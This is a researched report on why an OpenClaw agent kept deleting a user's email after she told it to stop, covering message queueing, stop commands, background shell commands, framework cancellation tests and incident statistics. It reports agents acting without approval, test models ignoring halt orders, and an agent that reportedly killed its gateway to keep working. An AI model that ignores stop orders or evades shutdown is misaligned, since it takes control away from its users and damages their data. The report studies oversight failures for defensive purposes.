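The simplest explanation is that the messages never reached the model. If the gateway was in its default queue mode and the run was still going at 6:03 PM, it would have held all four of her messages. That would also explain why the notes in the agent's commands, as Willison describes them, never refer to them. Her first message asked what the agent was doing. Models nearly always answer questions like that, even when they go on with the task, but the screenshot shows no answer.

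However, the missing answer is weaker evidence than it looks. According to OpenClaw's *Messages*, in a copy numbered 2026.2.5, OpenClaw did not by default send parts of a reply to the chat while the model was still writing it. If the model did write an answer between two commands, it might not have appeared on her phone before the run ended.

The phone could also have made her think the agent was reading her messages. OpenClaw marks incoming WhatsApp messages as read by default, so the sender sees blue ticks, except when users run the agent on their own number and write to themselves. The gateway sends these ticks whether or not the model has received anything. The typing indicator is more misleading because, on services that support it, it starts as soon as a message enters the queue, which according to the January manual is meant to make the wait feel normal. Someone who has just written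 "Stop don't do anything" may then see the indicator and conclude that the agent has read the order and is about to respond. The public material doesn't show whether Yue saw either signal.

The messages could have arrived late but still during the run only if Yue had switched to `steer` and a long command was in progress. The long command is plausible, because one of the agent's last notes in the screenshot is about looping until everything old was gone, which sounds like a single command working through many batches. If that loop was running at 6:03, "STOP OPENCLAW" would not have reached the agent until it finished, even under `steer`.

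Late delivery could explain her last message, but hardly all three orders. Landymore reports that new commands appeared after "Stop don't do anything". If the model wrote them in a new call, then under `steer` that call would have included at least her first order, sent at 6:01, and the model would have disregarded it. The model might instead have written all the commands in one reply before she objected, with some still waiting to run. The January version of `steer` rules this out because it cancelled commands that had not begun.

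In the January manual, `steer` falls back to `followup` if the run is not "streaming", a term the manual doesn't define there. The anonymous note interprets this to mean that the chat service must be set to show replies as the model writes them. If that is correct, a user could have chosen `steer` and still have had every message held until the end of the run. In Yue's case, the first explanation would then apply, that the model received none of her messages while it was deleting.

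The claim with the least support is that the model read Yue's orders and carried on, though most of the press coverage implies it. For that to have happened, OpenClaw must have been on a setting other than the default, or one run must have ended between 6:01 and 6:03 and a new one begun with her messages. A model could take "Do not do that" as an objection to one command and try another, because the order doesn't specify what "that" is. "Stop don't do anything" is much harder to misread in that way. The agent's apology doesn't help settle this, because it covered only the missing approval. Some models have acted to prevent their own shutdown in laboratory tests, but nothing in the public record of this case shows that Yue's agent did so.

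The first explanation seems the most likely, but the evidence doesn't settle the matter. It fits the default setting and everything in the screenshot, while the other two need extra assumptions about settings that Yue never described. If she was using `steer`, it becomes much more likely that the model read at least one order and kept going, which would be more worrying.

### The log that would decide it

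Someone could probably answer the question in a few minutes by reading the part of the session transcript on the Mac mini that follows "Do not do that". The transcript holds messages, replies and command results in order.

If Yue's order to stop appears between two command results and the model's next reply requests another deletion, the model received the order and continued deleting. If the order appears there several minutes after the time shown on the phone, and no further deletions follow, it arrived late. If no message from Yue appears until after the last deletion, the gateway held her messages for the whole run.

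Yue's three orders to stop may also be missing from the transcript. The January manual describes the queue as "in-process", so waiting messages exist only in the memory of the running gateway. Yue probably erased her orders when she killed the processes on the Mac mini. Chat services sometimes redeliver messages, so WhatsApp may have delivered her orders again once the gateway reconnected. If it did not, no model received them, and the agent would have learned of them only from her later message, in which she wrote that she had not been able to stop it.

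The current version of OpenClaw can save an incoming message to the transcript before processing it. In more recent incidents, finding a stop instruction in the transcript therefore no longer proves that the model had received it at the time.

The gateway's log is a second, less promising place to look. If detailed logging is on, the gateway records each run that waited more than about two seconds, in a line containing "queued for" and the wait in milliseconds. By default the log is in `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files, so it may have been deleted long ago.

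### Losing an instruction and missing an order to stop

Yue blamed compaction for the loss of her instruction to wait for approval, but her explanation does not cover what happened to the messages she sent later.

Compaction is unlikely to have affected the later orders. The model would have had to receive an order, keep deleting anyway, and then reach another compaction within a minute or two, in which the summary left the order out. Even that second compaction should have kept such a recent message.

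Each failure can also occur without the other. Suppose a user approves a clean-up, watches the first fifty emails disappear, and realises that the agent has misunderstood which newsletters to delete. No instruction has been lost, and the conversation may be far too short for compaction. But if the user objects in words that OpenClaw doesn't recognise as a stop command, `collect` will still hold the message until the agent has finished.

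If Yue had saved her rule in one of the agent's permanent files, the agent might never have started deleting. If it had started anyway, her messages would have waited just as long. With `steer`, her first order would probably have reached the model within seconds, as long as no long command was running. Some of her mail would already have been in the trash by then, because she could object only after seeing the deletions begin.

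## What an accepted stop reaches and what it leaves running

Even if Yue had sent the single word "stop", her email might have kept disappearing. In February, ending a run did not end a shell command that had been going for more than ten seconds, and the command could continue for up to half an hour.

### What ended with the run

OpenClaw's commit *Agents*, which added controls for helper agents, contains the stop code from the time of the six-word list. When a message matched the list and its sender was authorised, the gateway ended the run, emptied the session's queue and stopped any helpers.

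When the run ended, the provider's servers might still have been generating the model's next reply, but that reply was harmless because the loop that would have carried out its tool calls had stopped.

Emptying the queue also mattered because the gateway was probably holding Yue's earlier messages, which would otherwise have started a new run as soon as the old one ended. The model would then have received "Do not do that" at the end of a conversation full of half-finished deletions, and it might have resumed the clean-up. But emptying the queue also discards any useful question that was waiting, so the user has to ask it again.

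The model can hand part of a task to a helper, which is a second agent with its own session. For each helper still at work, the gateway emptied its queue and ended its run, then did the same for any helpers it had started. If the model had split the inbox among five helpers, one "stop" would have ended all five runs.

The gateway kept running, since it has to receive the user's next message. The conversation, including the request to clean up the inbox, stayed on disk.

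This stop code doesn't kill shell commands itself. The `exec` tool handles that, and it receives a cancel signal when the run ends. In an undated copy of OpenClaw's code, the tool then kills its command unless the command is in the background. That copy is probably from before 16 February, because it still uses a function that the developers removed in a rewrite around then. The exception for background commands remained after the rewrite, so it very likely applied to Yue's version too.

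### Ten seconds in the foreground

The agent loop waits for the result of a command running in the foreground. According to the February edition of OpenClaw's *Background Exec and Process Tool*, it waits ten seconds by default. The `exec` tool then moves the command to the background and gives the model an ID for it and a note that it is still running. The loop continues, and the command runs until it finishes or reaches its time limit, which is 1,800 seconds by default. The model can also put a command in the background immediately.

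Letting some commands continue after the run stops is useful because a user may want to cut off a rambling reply without losing twenty minutes of compiling a large program. But OpenClaw moved commands to the background based only on how long they had been running, so a loop that deleted email got the same protection.

OpenClaw can be set to ask the user to approve a command before running it. This precaution could make commands harder to stop, because the old code ran approved commands in the background from the start. A stop sent two seconds later would not have reached them.

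This example reuses the single long command from the earlier timeline and its invented durations, with five seconds of writing followed by sixty batches of twenty emails at five seconds each. This time the user sends "stop", and the gateway recognises it.

| When "stop" arrives | What the loop is doing | Emails in the trash at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0:03 | It has not started, because the model is still writing the command | 0 |
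| 0:12 | It is running in the foreground | 20 to 40 |
| 1:37 | It is running in the background | 1,200 |

If the gateway accepts a stop at 0:12, it kills both the run and the loop. By then one batch is already in the trash, and Gmail may have received the request for the second. If the stop comes at 1:37, the loop has already been in the background for more than a minute. The run ends and the user gets a confirmation, but the loop moves another 840 emails to the trash over the next three and a half minutes.

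The stop could kill this loop only between 0:05 and 0:15. In a very large inbox, the time limit would have ended the loop after 7,200 emails.

The agent can also start again when the loop ends. By default, when a background command exits, OpenClaw adds a notice to the session and requests a heartbeat, a run that starts without a message from the user. At 5:05 the model could therefore receive a notice that the clean-up command had finished, while the conversation still contained the request to clean up. It might then look for more old mail, even though the user had stopped it three and a half minutes earlier.

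(The ten-second rule does have one advantage. It frees the model to receive an ordinary message under `steer` while the loop is still going, and the model can then kill the loop.)

### Asking the agent to kill its own command

OpenClaw has since fixed most of this problem. According to the current edition of the same page, *Background exec and process tool*, a typed `/stop` also cancels ordinary commands that have moved to the background. OpenClaw then waits for their processes to end and reports if it could not confirm that they did. Stopped commands no longer wake the agent.

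As an exception, `/stop` does not end a command that the model started with the setting `background: true`. The manual reserves this setting for "a deliberately independent service", such as a web server, and these commands have no built-in time limit. The model chooses the setting, so it could mistakenly start a deletion loop that `/stop` would not end.

OpenClaw's current FAQ tells users to stop a background process by asking the agent to run `process action:kill` with the command's session ID. This is awkward in an emergency because the user has just stopped the agent and now has to start it again, in a conversation that is mostly about deleting email. The request also has the drawbacks, described earlier, of any order that goes through the model. The user may not know the session ID, in which case the agent has to list its commands first.

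A successful `kill` may mean only that OpenClaw has accepted the request. The result contains `terminationConfirmed: false` until a later check shows that the process has ended. A model could read the first result and tell the user that the command has stopped while the command is still moving mail.

### Killing a command and everything it started

A single shell command often involves several processes. When the model requests a loop like the one above, OpenClaw starts a shell, and the shell starts the mail program once for each batch. Killing only the shell ends the loop but lets the current batch finish. If the loop is in a script that the shell starts as a separate process, killing only the shell can leave the whole loop running.

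macOS and Linux put processes into groups so that a program can send a signal to every member of a group at once. For most commands, the old `exec` code requested a new group. OpenClaw's *PTY and Process Supervision Plan* (2026), last updated a week before Yue's posts, marks as finished a change that ends the whole tree of processes under a command when it is cancelled or reaches its time limit.

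A process can leave its group, though, and some programs do so on purpose to keep running in the background. According to the current manual, OpenClaw on macOS cannot see a process that has left its group, and the process keeps running even after the gateway stops.

There are also two ways to end a process. The signal SIGTERM is a request to exit. The program can save its files and close its connections first, or it can ignore the request. SIGKILL makes the operating system end the process at once, and the program cannot block or delay it.

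OpenClaw used to send SIGKILL immediately. Sauer and James (2026) changed this on 16 February in *fix(process): graceful process tree termination with SIGTERM before SIGKILL*. The new code sends SIGTERM to the process group, waits three seconds by default, and sends SIGKILL if anything is still alive. One of their reasons was that an immediate kill leaves a process no time to end its own children. This matters when a child has left the group, because the parent may be the only program with a record of it.

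The change missed a second copy of the old code, which the chat command `!stop` used. This command is separate from `/stop` and kills background shell processes. GitHub's *OpenClaw has incomplete Fix for CVE-2026-27486* (2026), a security advisory from 30 March, describes a test in which a shell process was set to write a file when it received SIGTERM. The old code killed the process before it wrote the file, while the corrected code let it write the file and exit by itself. The advisory rates the fault as medium severity and warns of damaged files, leftover lock files and incomplete audit logs. Release 2026.3.24 fixed the fault.

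For someone watching their email disappear, the old behaviour of killing the process immediately would probably have been better. A simple mail script has little to save, and killing it on the home computer cannot damage a mailbox on Google's servers. If the script handles SIGTERM by finishing its work first, the three-second grace period could let it delete another batch. The grace period makes more sense when the command is writing to a local database. A stop command could offer both methods, but a panicking user should not have to choose between them.

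Cleanup can also kill processes it shouldn't. Up to version 2026.2.13, one of OpenClaw's cleanup routines selected processes whose command lines matched a pattern, without checking that OpenClaw had started them. On a shared computer, it could kill another person's processes.

### A stopped command that was still running

A user with only a phone cannot check which processes are running and has to trust what the chat shows. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* describes a test in which the interface wrongly showed that a command had stopped. ConnectOnion is a Python framework for building agents. An operator approved `sleep 120`, which does nothing for two minutes, and then pressed Stop in the browser. The page promptly marked the command as interrupted, with an exit code of 1, but the developers found both the shell and its `sleep 120` child process still running on the computer.

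ConnectOnion had been running its tools on a separate thread, a strand of work inside the same program. Python has no safe way to kill an arbitrary thread, so after a Stop the framework abandoned the thread and ignored its later output. This kept late results out of the conversation, but the shell command was still running, so the exit code on the screen did not come from it.

The developers changed the shell tool for agents that users control through the browser. It now starts each command in its own process group, checks regularly whether the user has pressed Stop, and if so ends the whole group. Their new test starts a real child process, records its process ID, sends the same interrupt as the Stop button, and checks that no process with that ID exists. A test that looked only at the browser page would have passed with the old code too.

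This was one test of one framework, and `sleep 120` is harmless, but other developers have made a similar mistake. In *terminal*, Melnychuk fixed a Stop button in the code editor Zed that had killed only the shell, so programs the shell had started kept running.

OpenClaw's own confirmation in February could be misread in the same way. It could mention helpers but not shell commands, and with no helpers it read "Agent was aborted." In the third row of the table above, the user would have received that message with 840 emails still left to delete. It was accurate about the run, but most people would take it to mean that the deleting had stopped.

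### Work that resumes after a restart

Killing the gateway's process stops more than `/stop` does, because no run can continue without the gateway. But the operating system may start a new gateway shortly afterwards, and what the agent then does depends on the version.

In February, the OpenClaw plan ruled out picking up running shell commands after a restart, to avoid the risks of saving only part of a command's state. The gateway kept its records of background commands only in memory, so they were lost when it stopped.

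The current version does much more to resume interrupted work. At startup, OpenClaw looks for sessions that were still active when the old gateway ended, even if it crashed or was killed. It sends each session a message telling the agent that a restart interrupted its work and that it should continue from the transcript, and it retries up to three times. This is useful after a power cut, but killing the gateway to stop a runaway agent leaves the same traces as a crash, so the new gateway may tell the agent to continue the task.

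A similar notice covers background commands that the restart interrupted. It starts a new run in which the agent can decide whether to repeat the command, so the model would decide whether to run a killed deletion loop again.

According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, helper agents can resume after a restart unless the user explicitly stopped them. With the current version, it is therefore probably worth sending `/stop` before killing anything, even if the agent seems not to react.

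*When your agent becomes the thing you need to debug* (claudenews, 2026) discusses a dev.to post by someone who was repairing their own OpenClaw installation. Each time the gateway restarted, the agent reportedly resumed its interrupted work, then killed the gateway again so that it could keep going. The account is second-hand and includes no logs or version number, so the details may be wrong. The mechanism is plausible, because an agent with `exec` can kill the gateway as easily as any other process, and the restart feature prompts the agent to resume its work.

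The same agent also used 1,340 turns in one week on scheduled monitoring jobs, according to claudenews. Scheduled jobs are another way work can restart, because ending a run doesn't remove the schedule. The gateway starts another run when the next job is due.

Yue's agent apparently did not resume deleting email after she killed the processes. She questioned it in the chat afterward, so a gateway was running again by then, but she reported no further deletions.

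### Why killing everything worked

Yue evidently ended the gateway and whatever the agent had started, though she can't literally have killed "all the processes on the host", since those would include parts of macOS. Killing the processes worked because it bypassed the gateway and the model, and it also reached commands running in the background.

Killing only the gateway might not have stopped the deletions. According to the current manual, a command on a Mac can survive a killed gateway and keep running until it next writes output. A loop that prints a line after each batch would soon end, but one that prints nothing could work through the entire inbox. The February version may have behaved differently. By killing everything, Yue avoided having to work out which processes mattered while her email was being deleted.

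Killing the processes on the Mac mini could not bring back any mail. An email moved to the trash is a side effect, a change outside the agent's program that remains when the program ends. Gmail's only link to the processes was the requests they sent, so it could still carry out a request it received just before Yue killed the process behind it. The credentials also stayed on the computer, so a restarted agent could have opened the mailbox again unless she revoked its access.

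To restore her inbox, Yue had to find the emails the agent had moved. Some were in the trash and others were in the archive, possibly mixed with messages she had archived herself. Killing the processes could have made that search harder. In February, OpenClaw kept the output of background commands in memory and copied it into the conversation only if the agent requested it. If a background loop had been printing the subject of each email it moved, part of that list would have been lost when the gateway stopped.

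## How stop functions perform in controlled tests

Like OpenClaw, other agent software can keep working after a stop. Tests from July 2026 covered six widely used frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents. In all six, an action could still take effect after the program had reported a cancellation.

### What a stop has to guarantee

Agent frameworks offer three kinds of stop function: cancellation, time limits, and pauses in which a person approves or rejects an action. The July tests judged them by four conditions:

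1. While a run waits for approval, no action that should be waiting goes ahead.
2. An action that the person rejects never happens.
3. When the run resumes, nothing it did before the pause happens a second time.
4. After the program has reported a cancellation or an expired time limit, no further action from that run takes effect.

A stop function that meets these conditions is a true stop. The conditions cover only side effects, so a program can keep computing for another minute and still pass if it changes nothing outside itself. They also don't require a stop to undo anything.

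In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) sets further requirements for a harness, the program around a model that carries out its tool calls, as OpenClaw does. After a stop, the harness should start no new tool and send no new request to the model. It should also withdraw any approval question still on the screen, stop the agent's helpers, tell the model accurately what happened, and exit cleanly. A command that passes its time limit must either end, with a result that records the timeout, or move to the background, where the harness tracks it until it ends.

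The rule about approval questions prevents a user who taps "Allow" a moment too late from setting off a step in a run that has already stopped. The rule about a true account matters when the run later continues. If the harness reports a stop to the model as a refusal, the model may avoid an action that nobody objected to. The opposite mistake is worse for an inbox, because if the harness reports a half-finished deletion as "did not run", the model has no reason to check what is missing.

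### Small programs without a model

The six frameworks were LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. All except LangGraph.js use Python.

For each framework, the tester wrote small programs that contained no language model. Each program made the framework start an action that would leave an entry in a log, then paused the run, cancelled it, or let a deadline pass. The tester had defined violations in advance. For cancellation, a violation was a log entry that appeared after the program had received confirmation that the run was over.

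Using a scripted program instead of a live model made the results easier to interpret. A live model may request different actions each time, so a failure could come from the model or the framework. The script always requests the same actions. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments. However, these tests show only what a framework allows, not how often it happens in actual use.

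### How an action lands after a cancellation

Suppose an agent has a tool that moves twenty emails to the trash. The tool is an ordinary Python function, which sends a request to Gmail and waits for the answer. An action can then take effect after a cancellation as follows:

1. The framework starts the function on a separate thread, so that the rest of the program can keep working.
2. In the main part of the program, a task waits for the thread's result.
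3. The user cancels the run, and the framework ends the waiting task.
4. The program reports that the run is over.
5. The thread, which has received no signal, sends its request, and Gmail moves the twenty emails.
6. The function returns its result, but the task that was waiting for it no longer exists, so nothing appears in the chat.

ConnectOnion's Stop button failed the same way. A time limit can lead to the same sequence, except that a timer takes the user's place at step 3.

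Python also has asynchronous functions, which hand control back to the main program whenever they have to wait. The framework can cancel the function at that point, so the rest of its code doesn't run. LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK all passed the cancellation test with asynchronous tools and failed it with tools running on a thread, and someone pressing Stop can't tell which kind is running.

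In JavaScript, even asynchronous code failed to stop. LangGraph.js passes a cancellation on as an abort signal, but JavaScript cannot interrupt an operation that is already under way. If the tool's own code never checks for the signal, the action goes ahead.

| Framework | Can an action land after a reported cancellation? | Can one land after a reported time limit? |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes, if the tool runs on a thread | Yes |
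| LangGraph.js | Yes, even if the tool is asynchronous | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, if the tool runs on a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, if the tool runs on a thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, if the tool runs on a thread | No |
| CrewAI | Yes | No, because the report comes only after the action |

The results for time limits vary more, which suggests that the failures are avoidable. OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow a time limit on an ordinary function, so the developer gets an error while building the agent instead of a false report later. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run in the versions tested, so the tester applied a deadline from the surrounding program. These two failures are therefore weaker evidence about the frameworks themselves.

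CrewAI meets the fourth condition, but its time limit doesn't stop the work. It waits until the work has finished, then accurately reports that the limit expired. If a user set a ten-second limit on a five-minute deletion loop, the loop would run for the full five minutes before CrewAI reported that time had run out.

Other software has similar gaps. *Airlock* (2026) compares the built-in controls of several agent systems, including AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework. When a user cancels an AutoGen run, asynchronous tools end, but ordinary functions and the message in progress finish first. A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, provides only for an attempt to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed", a caveat that at least warns developers to check whether the cancellation worked.

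The tester also tried Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably that many developers would consider as a replacement. A job that ran without contacting Temporal finished its action after the cancellation. The same job stopped in time when it regularly sent Temporal messages confirming that it was still running, because Temporal delivers cancellations in its replies to those messages. Temporal's documentation describes this, so a developer who reads it can build a tool that stops when cancelled.

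The tester considers these late actions less serious than the approval failures described below, because a cancellation leaves at most one action still running. That reasoning is reasonable for a tool that sends one request, but not for a loop that goes through an entire inbox.

### Stopping and killing a complete agent program

Joshi tested Crewroom, a complete program that Joshi had built as a private desktop harness. The tests ran Crewroom in a mode where it takes one instruction, prints the result and exits. Scripted replies replaced the model.

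In three runs, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a thirty-second command. Each time, Crewroom immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and completed its side effect. Crewroom waited for it and exited with a success code after about thirty seconds. Crewroom did meet one of Joshi's requirements by sending no new request to the model. In a single run of another test, a command with a three-second time limit produced the message "timed out after 3s", then finished anyway and kept the run open for 45 seconds.

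Killing Crewroom from outside worked better than its built-in stop function, which had left a command running. In three further runs, Joshi killed the whole program four seconds into a thirty-second command, and the command stopped too. When Joshi resumed the session, the model received a note that the outcome was unknown and that it should check before trying again. Yue also stopped OpenClaw by killing everything from outside. This doesn't work for every program, because some commands keep running after the program that started them has ended.

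Joshi already had automated tests for stopping Crewroom at each stage of a run, but they missed the fault. Developers of other agents could easily be in the same position, because a stop function has to work in every mode and with every kind of tool, and tests cover only the combinations someone thought of.

These results come from a handful of runs on one program, Crewroom, which the public can't obtain. Joshi, who built it, also chose the requirements and scored the results. A builder has reason to be lenient, but Joshi still marked Crewroom as failing 14 of the 30 items on the full checklist, including those on stopping and time limits.

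People also use Stop far more often than emergencies alone would require. In about three weeks of logs from one person's use of Crewroom, 320 runs finished normally and the person stopped another 40. Most of those stops were probably routine corrections, where the person wouldn't have noticed if a command had kept running for another half minute.

### Pauses that hold back only one action

When a model requests several actions in one reply, many frameworks run them at the same time. In the July tests, one of two simultaneous actions triggered a request for approval. In all five frameworks that can ask before an action, the other action ran before the person answered, so rejecting the request could not prevent it. The comparison excluded CrewAI because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

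Answering faster would not have helped. The second action finished before the framework was ready to receive an answer.

To find out which actions still run while a workflow is paused for approval, the tester generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request. All 577 actions in the same step as the request ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval ran, nor did any of the 331 that LangGraph had scheduled for later steps.

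LangGraph therefore reliably held back whatever the developer had placed behind the approval. Whether it should have held back other actions too depends on what a pause is supposed to cover. If the developer attached the approval to one action, the code worked as written. But a user who sees "waiting for your approval" will probably assume that the whole agent has paused, and may spend ten minutes deciding about one deletion while another has already gone through.

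Both versions of LangGraph had a different problem when resuming. After an approval, they rerun the interrupted step from the beginning, so anything the step did before the pause happens twice, as LangGraph's documentation describes. Moving the same email to the trash twice does no harm, but sending the same reply twice might. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK keep a record of completed work and passed this test.

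The tester then connected live models to LangGraph and ran three tasks, chosen because they were likely to make a model request several actions at once. An action leaked through the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

The test program put the approval request on one branch and the risky action on another, so a leak was certain whenever the model requested the risky action together with something else. The total of 18 percent therefore doesn't estimate how often approvals fail in practice, and the differences between the models reflect how often each one combines actions. DeepSeek's zero doesn't mean it would stop when paused.

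Ordinary tasks rarely trigger the fault. The tester recorded how GPT-4o and Claude handled τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. None of the 71 replies that contained a consequential action also contained a harmless lookup. The models tended to look up several things at once and then act one step at a time. GPT-4o wrote 52 of the 71 replies and requested two consequential actions together in 9 of them, while Claude never did.

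This caution disappeared when a task called for two separate actions, such as publishing an update and announcing it. In all 500 runs across five such tasks, GPT-4o requested both actions in the same reply. Deleting newsletters from three senders is a similar task, so a model might well send three deletion commands at once. A user who rejected one could find that the other two had already run. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may divide their work differently.

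### A gate that every action must pass

The tester's proposed repair leaves the frameworks unchanged and adds a separate program, a gate, between the tools and the outside world. Before a tool changes anything, it sends the gate a request that identifies the run and the action. It acts only if the gate releases the action. The gate makes its checks in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
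2. If it has already released the same action once, it refuses.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

With the gate in place, the thread in the earlier example can safely keep running after the user cancels the run. When the thread tries to move the twenty emails, the gate detects the cancellation and blocks the move.

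The gate blocked every kind of failure that the tests had found in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked when their actions went through it. It also let legitimate work through, releasing all twenty changes that the agent tried to make in twenty simulated customer-service conversations. It usually delayed each change by about one millisecond, in conversations that lasted more than half a minute. Saving each decision to disk, so that it survives a crash, raises the delay to about ten milliseconds. Nobody would notice either delay when deleting email. Connecting a tool to the gate takes 22 lines of code in Python and 42 in JavaScript.

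If the gate breaks down, the tools do not run. That would be annoying during a routine task, but it is safer for actions that are hard to undo.

The repair works only if no action can bypass the gate. If a developer connects nine tools to the gate and forgets the tenth, the agent can still use the tenth after a stop. The hard part is finding every such tool in a large program. On Linux, the operating system can block a tool's network access to everything except the gate, so a forgotten tool produces an error instead of acting unnoticed. The tester built this protection only for Linux, and Yue's agent ran on a Mac.

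An agent that can run shell commands is harder to contain. If the gate checks only the call to OpenClaw's `exec` tool, it will allow a loop through an entire inbox as a single action, and a later cancellation cannot stop the loop. The gate would have to check each request the loop sends to Gmail.

In the earlier example, a single loop moves sixty batches of twenty emails to the trash, and the user's "stop" arrives at 1:37, during the nineteenth batch. A gate that checks every batch would refuse the twentieth, leaving 380 emails in the trash. If the gate had checked only the original command, all 1,200 would end up there, the same as with no gate.

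One person chose the four conditions, ran the tests, and built the gate that fixes the problems the tests revealed. This matters little for the cancellation results, because the test programs are short and give the same results every time, and those results agree with what *Airlock* lists for other software. It matters more for the gate, because its builder is the only source for how well it works.

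### From the tests to Yue's inbox

The six frameworks did not include OpenClaw. LangGraph.js is the closest comparison, because both run on Node, which executes JavaScript outside a browser. OpenClaw's `exec` tool did respond to cancellation in February, except for background commands, unlike a tool that never checks the abort signal. The tests support the general explanation of why a stop can leave work running, but can't show how any particular version of OpenClaw behaves.

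One benchmark did use OpenClaw agents. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, gave them 900 high-risk tasks, such as spying out an internal network, along with a restriction the agent was supposed to respect. With GPT-5.2 as the model, the agent went ahead despite the restriction in 63 percent of the tasks. Safety add-ons lowered this to 58 or 59 percent, depending on the type. The restrictions were part of the task text, so the benchmark measured whether the model obeyed written instructions and did not test `/stop`.

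The July tests and Joshi's also begin after the program has accepted a stop, whereas the program very likely never accepted Yue's three orders. Abak (2026) makes the same distinction in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF. A record that someone sent a stop does not establish that the part of the system meant to enforce it received or applied it.

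*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) comes closer to Yue's situation because it compares a stop order that relies on the model to obey it with one that the surrounding program enforces. Agents were checking a server's disk space, memory and running programs when they received an order to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not stop in any of 40 attempts. In half of them, the order was a message in the conversation, and the agents mentioned it every time but still finished their checks. In the other half, it was part of a command's output, and they never mentioned it. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of its runs.

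These results make it more believable that a model could read "Stop don't do anything" and carry on without having a goal of resisting. They are not evidence that Yue's agent did so. The models tested are old, and the model behind her agent is unknown. The test agents may also have been readier to finish their task because it was a harmless server check.

Munirathinam also tested a small piece of code, added to the program around the model, that checked for the halt order and ended the agent's loop itself. It stopped the agent in all 120 runs, across six models, while models left to obey the same order on the same task stopped in only 23 percent of runs. But the code recognised the order by a fixed marker at the start of a line, so, like OpenClaw's six-word list, it would have ignored "STOP OPENCLAW".

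## What records of other incidents show about stopping

In most recorded cases of AI harm, nothing interrupted the system. Yue's case is unusual because she was watching, objected within minutes, and eventually stopped her agent. Other users have lost far more in less time than she took to send four messages.

### A count of 1,213 incidents

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, used the AI Incident Database to find out how often anyone or anything stops a harmful AI system. Perez developed the coding questions on 80 of the 1,480 incidents in a May 2026 copy of the database. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 from the same news reports, each without access to the other's answers.

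The models classified incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Excluding the 187 incidents in which AI was not classified as central left 1,213.

The study counts an interruption as a stop only if it happens while the harm is under way. In 2016, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but that doesn't count as a stop because the collision was already over.

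Nothing stopped the system in 80 percent of the incidents (972 of 1,213). Of the 241 stops, 76 were decisions by companies or other private bodies, 58 came from government agencies, 41 from courts, and 34 from platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, which is probably what most people think of as a "stop button".

Yue's case would count as a stop, since by her own account the agent was still deleting mail when she killed its processes. But it is not among the 1,213, because the database's editors added it in June, after the date of the copy. Perez doesn't mention Yue or OpenClaw.

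### How reliable the coding is

In 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system, and in 60 percent they agreed on whether a stop would have been possible. These figures partly reflect chance, because most incidents had no stop, and two coders who nearly always answered "no stop" would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second.

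Perez fixed the coding questions before the models began. The rules for settling disagreements came after both models had finished and Perez had looked at their disagreements on 200 incidents, but before Perez or anyone else applied them to the whole set. When no other rule settled a disagreement, Perez counted the incident as stopped. Counting those incidents as not stopped would raise the share without a stop to about 86 percent. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five, so two models can make the same mistake.

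A bigger problem is that the database contains only publicly reported incidents, and someone who stops an agent after three emails has little to report. The 80 percent therefore doesn't mean that four out of five attempts to stop an AI system fail. In many incidents, no one may have tried to stop the system. Much of the database is about deepfakes and misinformation, where the harm often continues through copies that other people share.

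### Stops that nobody used

Only 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems, which Perez defines as those that pursue a goal over several steps with little human supervision. Yue's agent fits that description. The 120 incidents divide as follows:

- Something stopped the system in 38.
- A stop was available in 47, but nobody used it.
- The technology for a stop was missing in 30.
- The technology existed in 5, but nobody had the legal authority to require its use.

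Perez focuses on the 35 incidents in which a stop was possible but missing, and finds that the gap was mostly technical. For less autonomous systems, the gap was legal in 501 of 597 such incidents. The technical finding is weak evidence about email agents, because 15 of the 30 systems were vehicles, 8 were robots, and only 6 were software agents.

The 47 incidents in which a stop was available but unused are more relevant to Yue's case. (Perez does not give this number, but it follows from the other totals.) OpenClaw had a working stop command, and she didn't send it. If the agent had finished before she reached the Mac mini, her case would probably have belonged in this group. The number is rough because the two models often disagreed about whether a stop was available, and they were even less reliable at judging how autonomous a system was.

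People overlook stop functions that are much easier to find than OpenClaw's. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign plausibly explains the faster response, but two accidents aren't enough to prove it.

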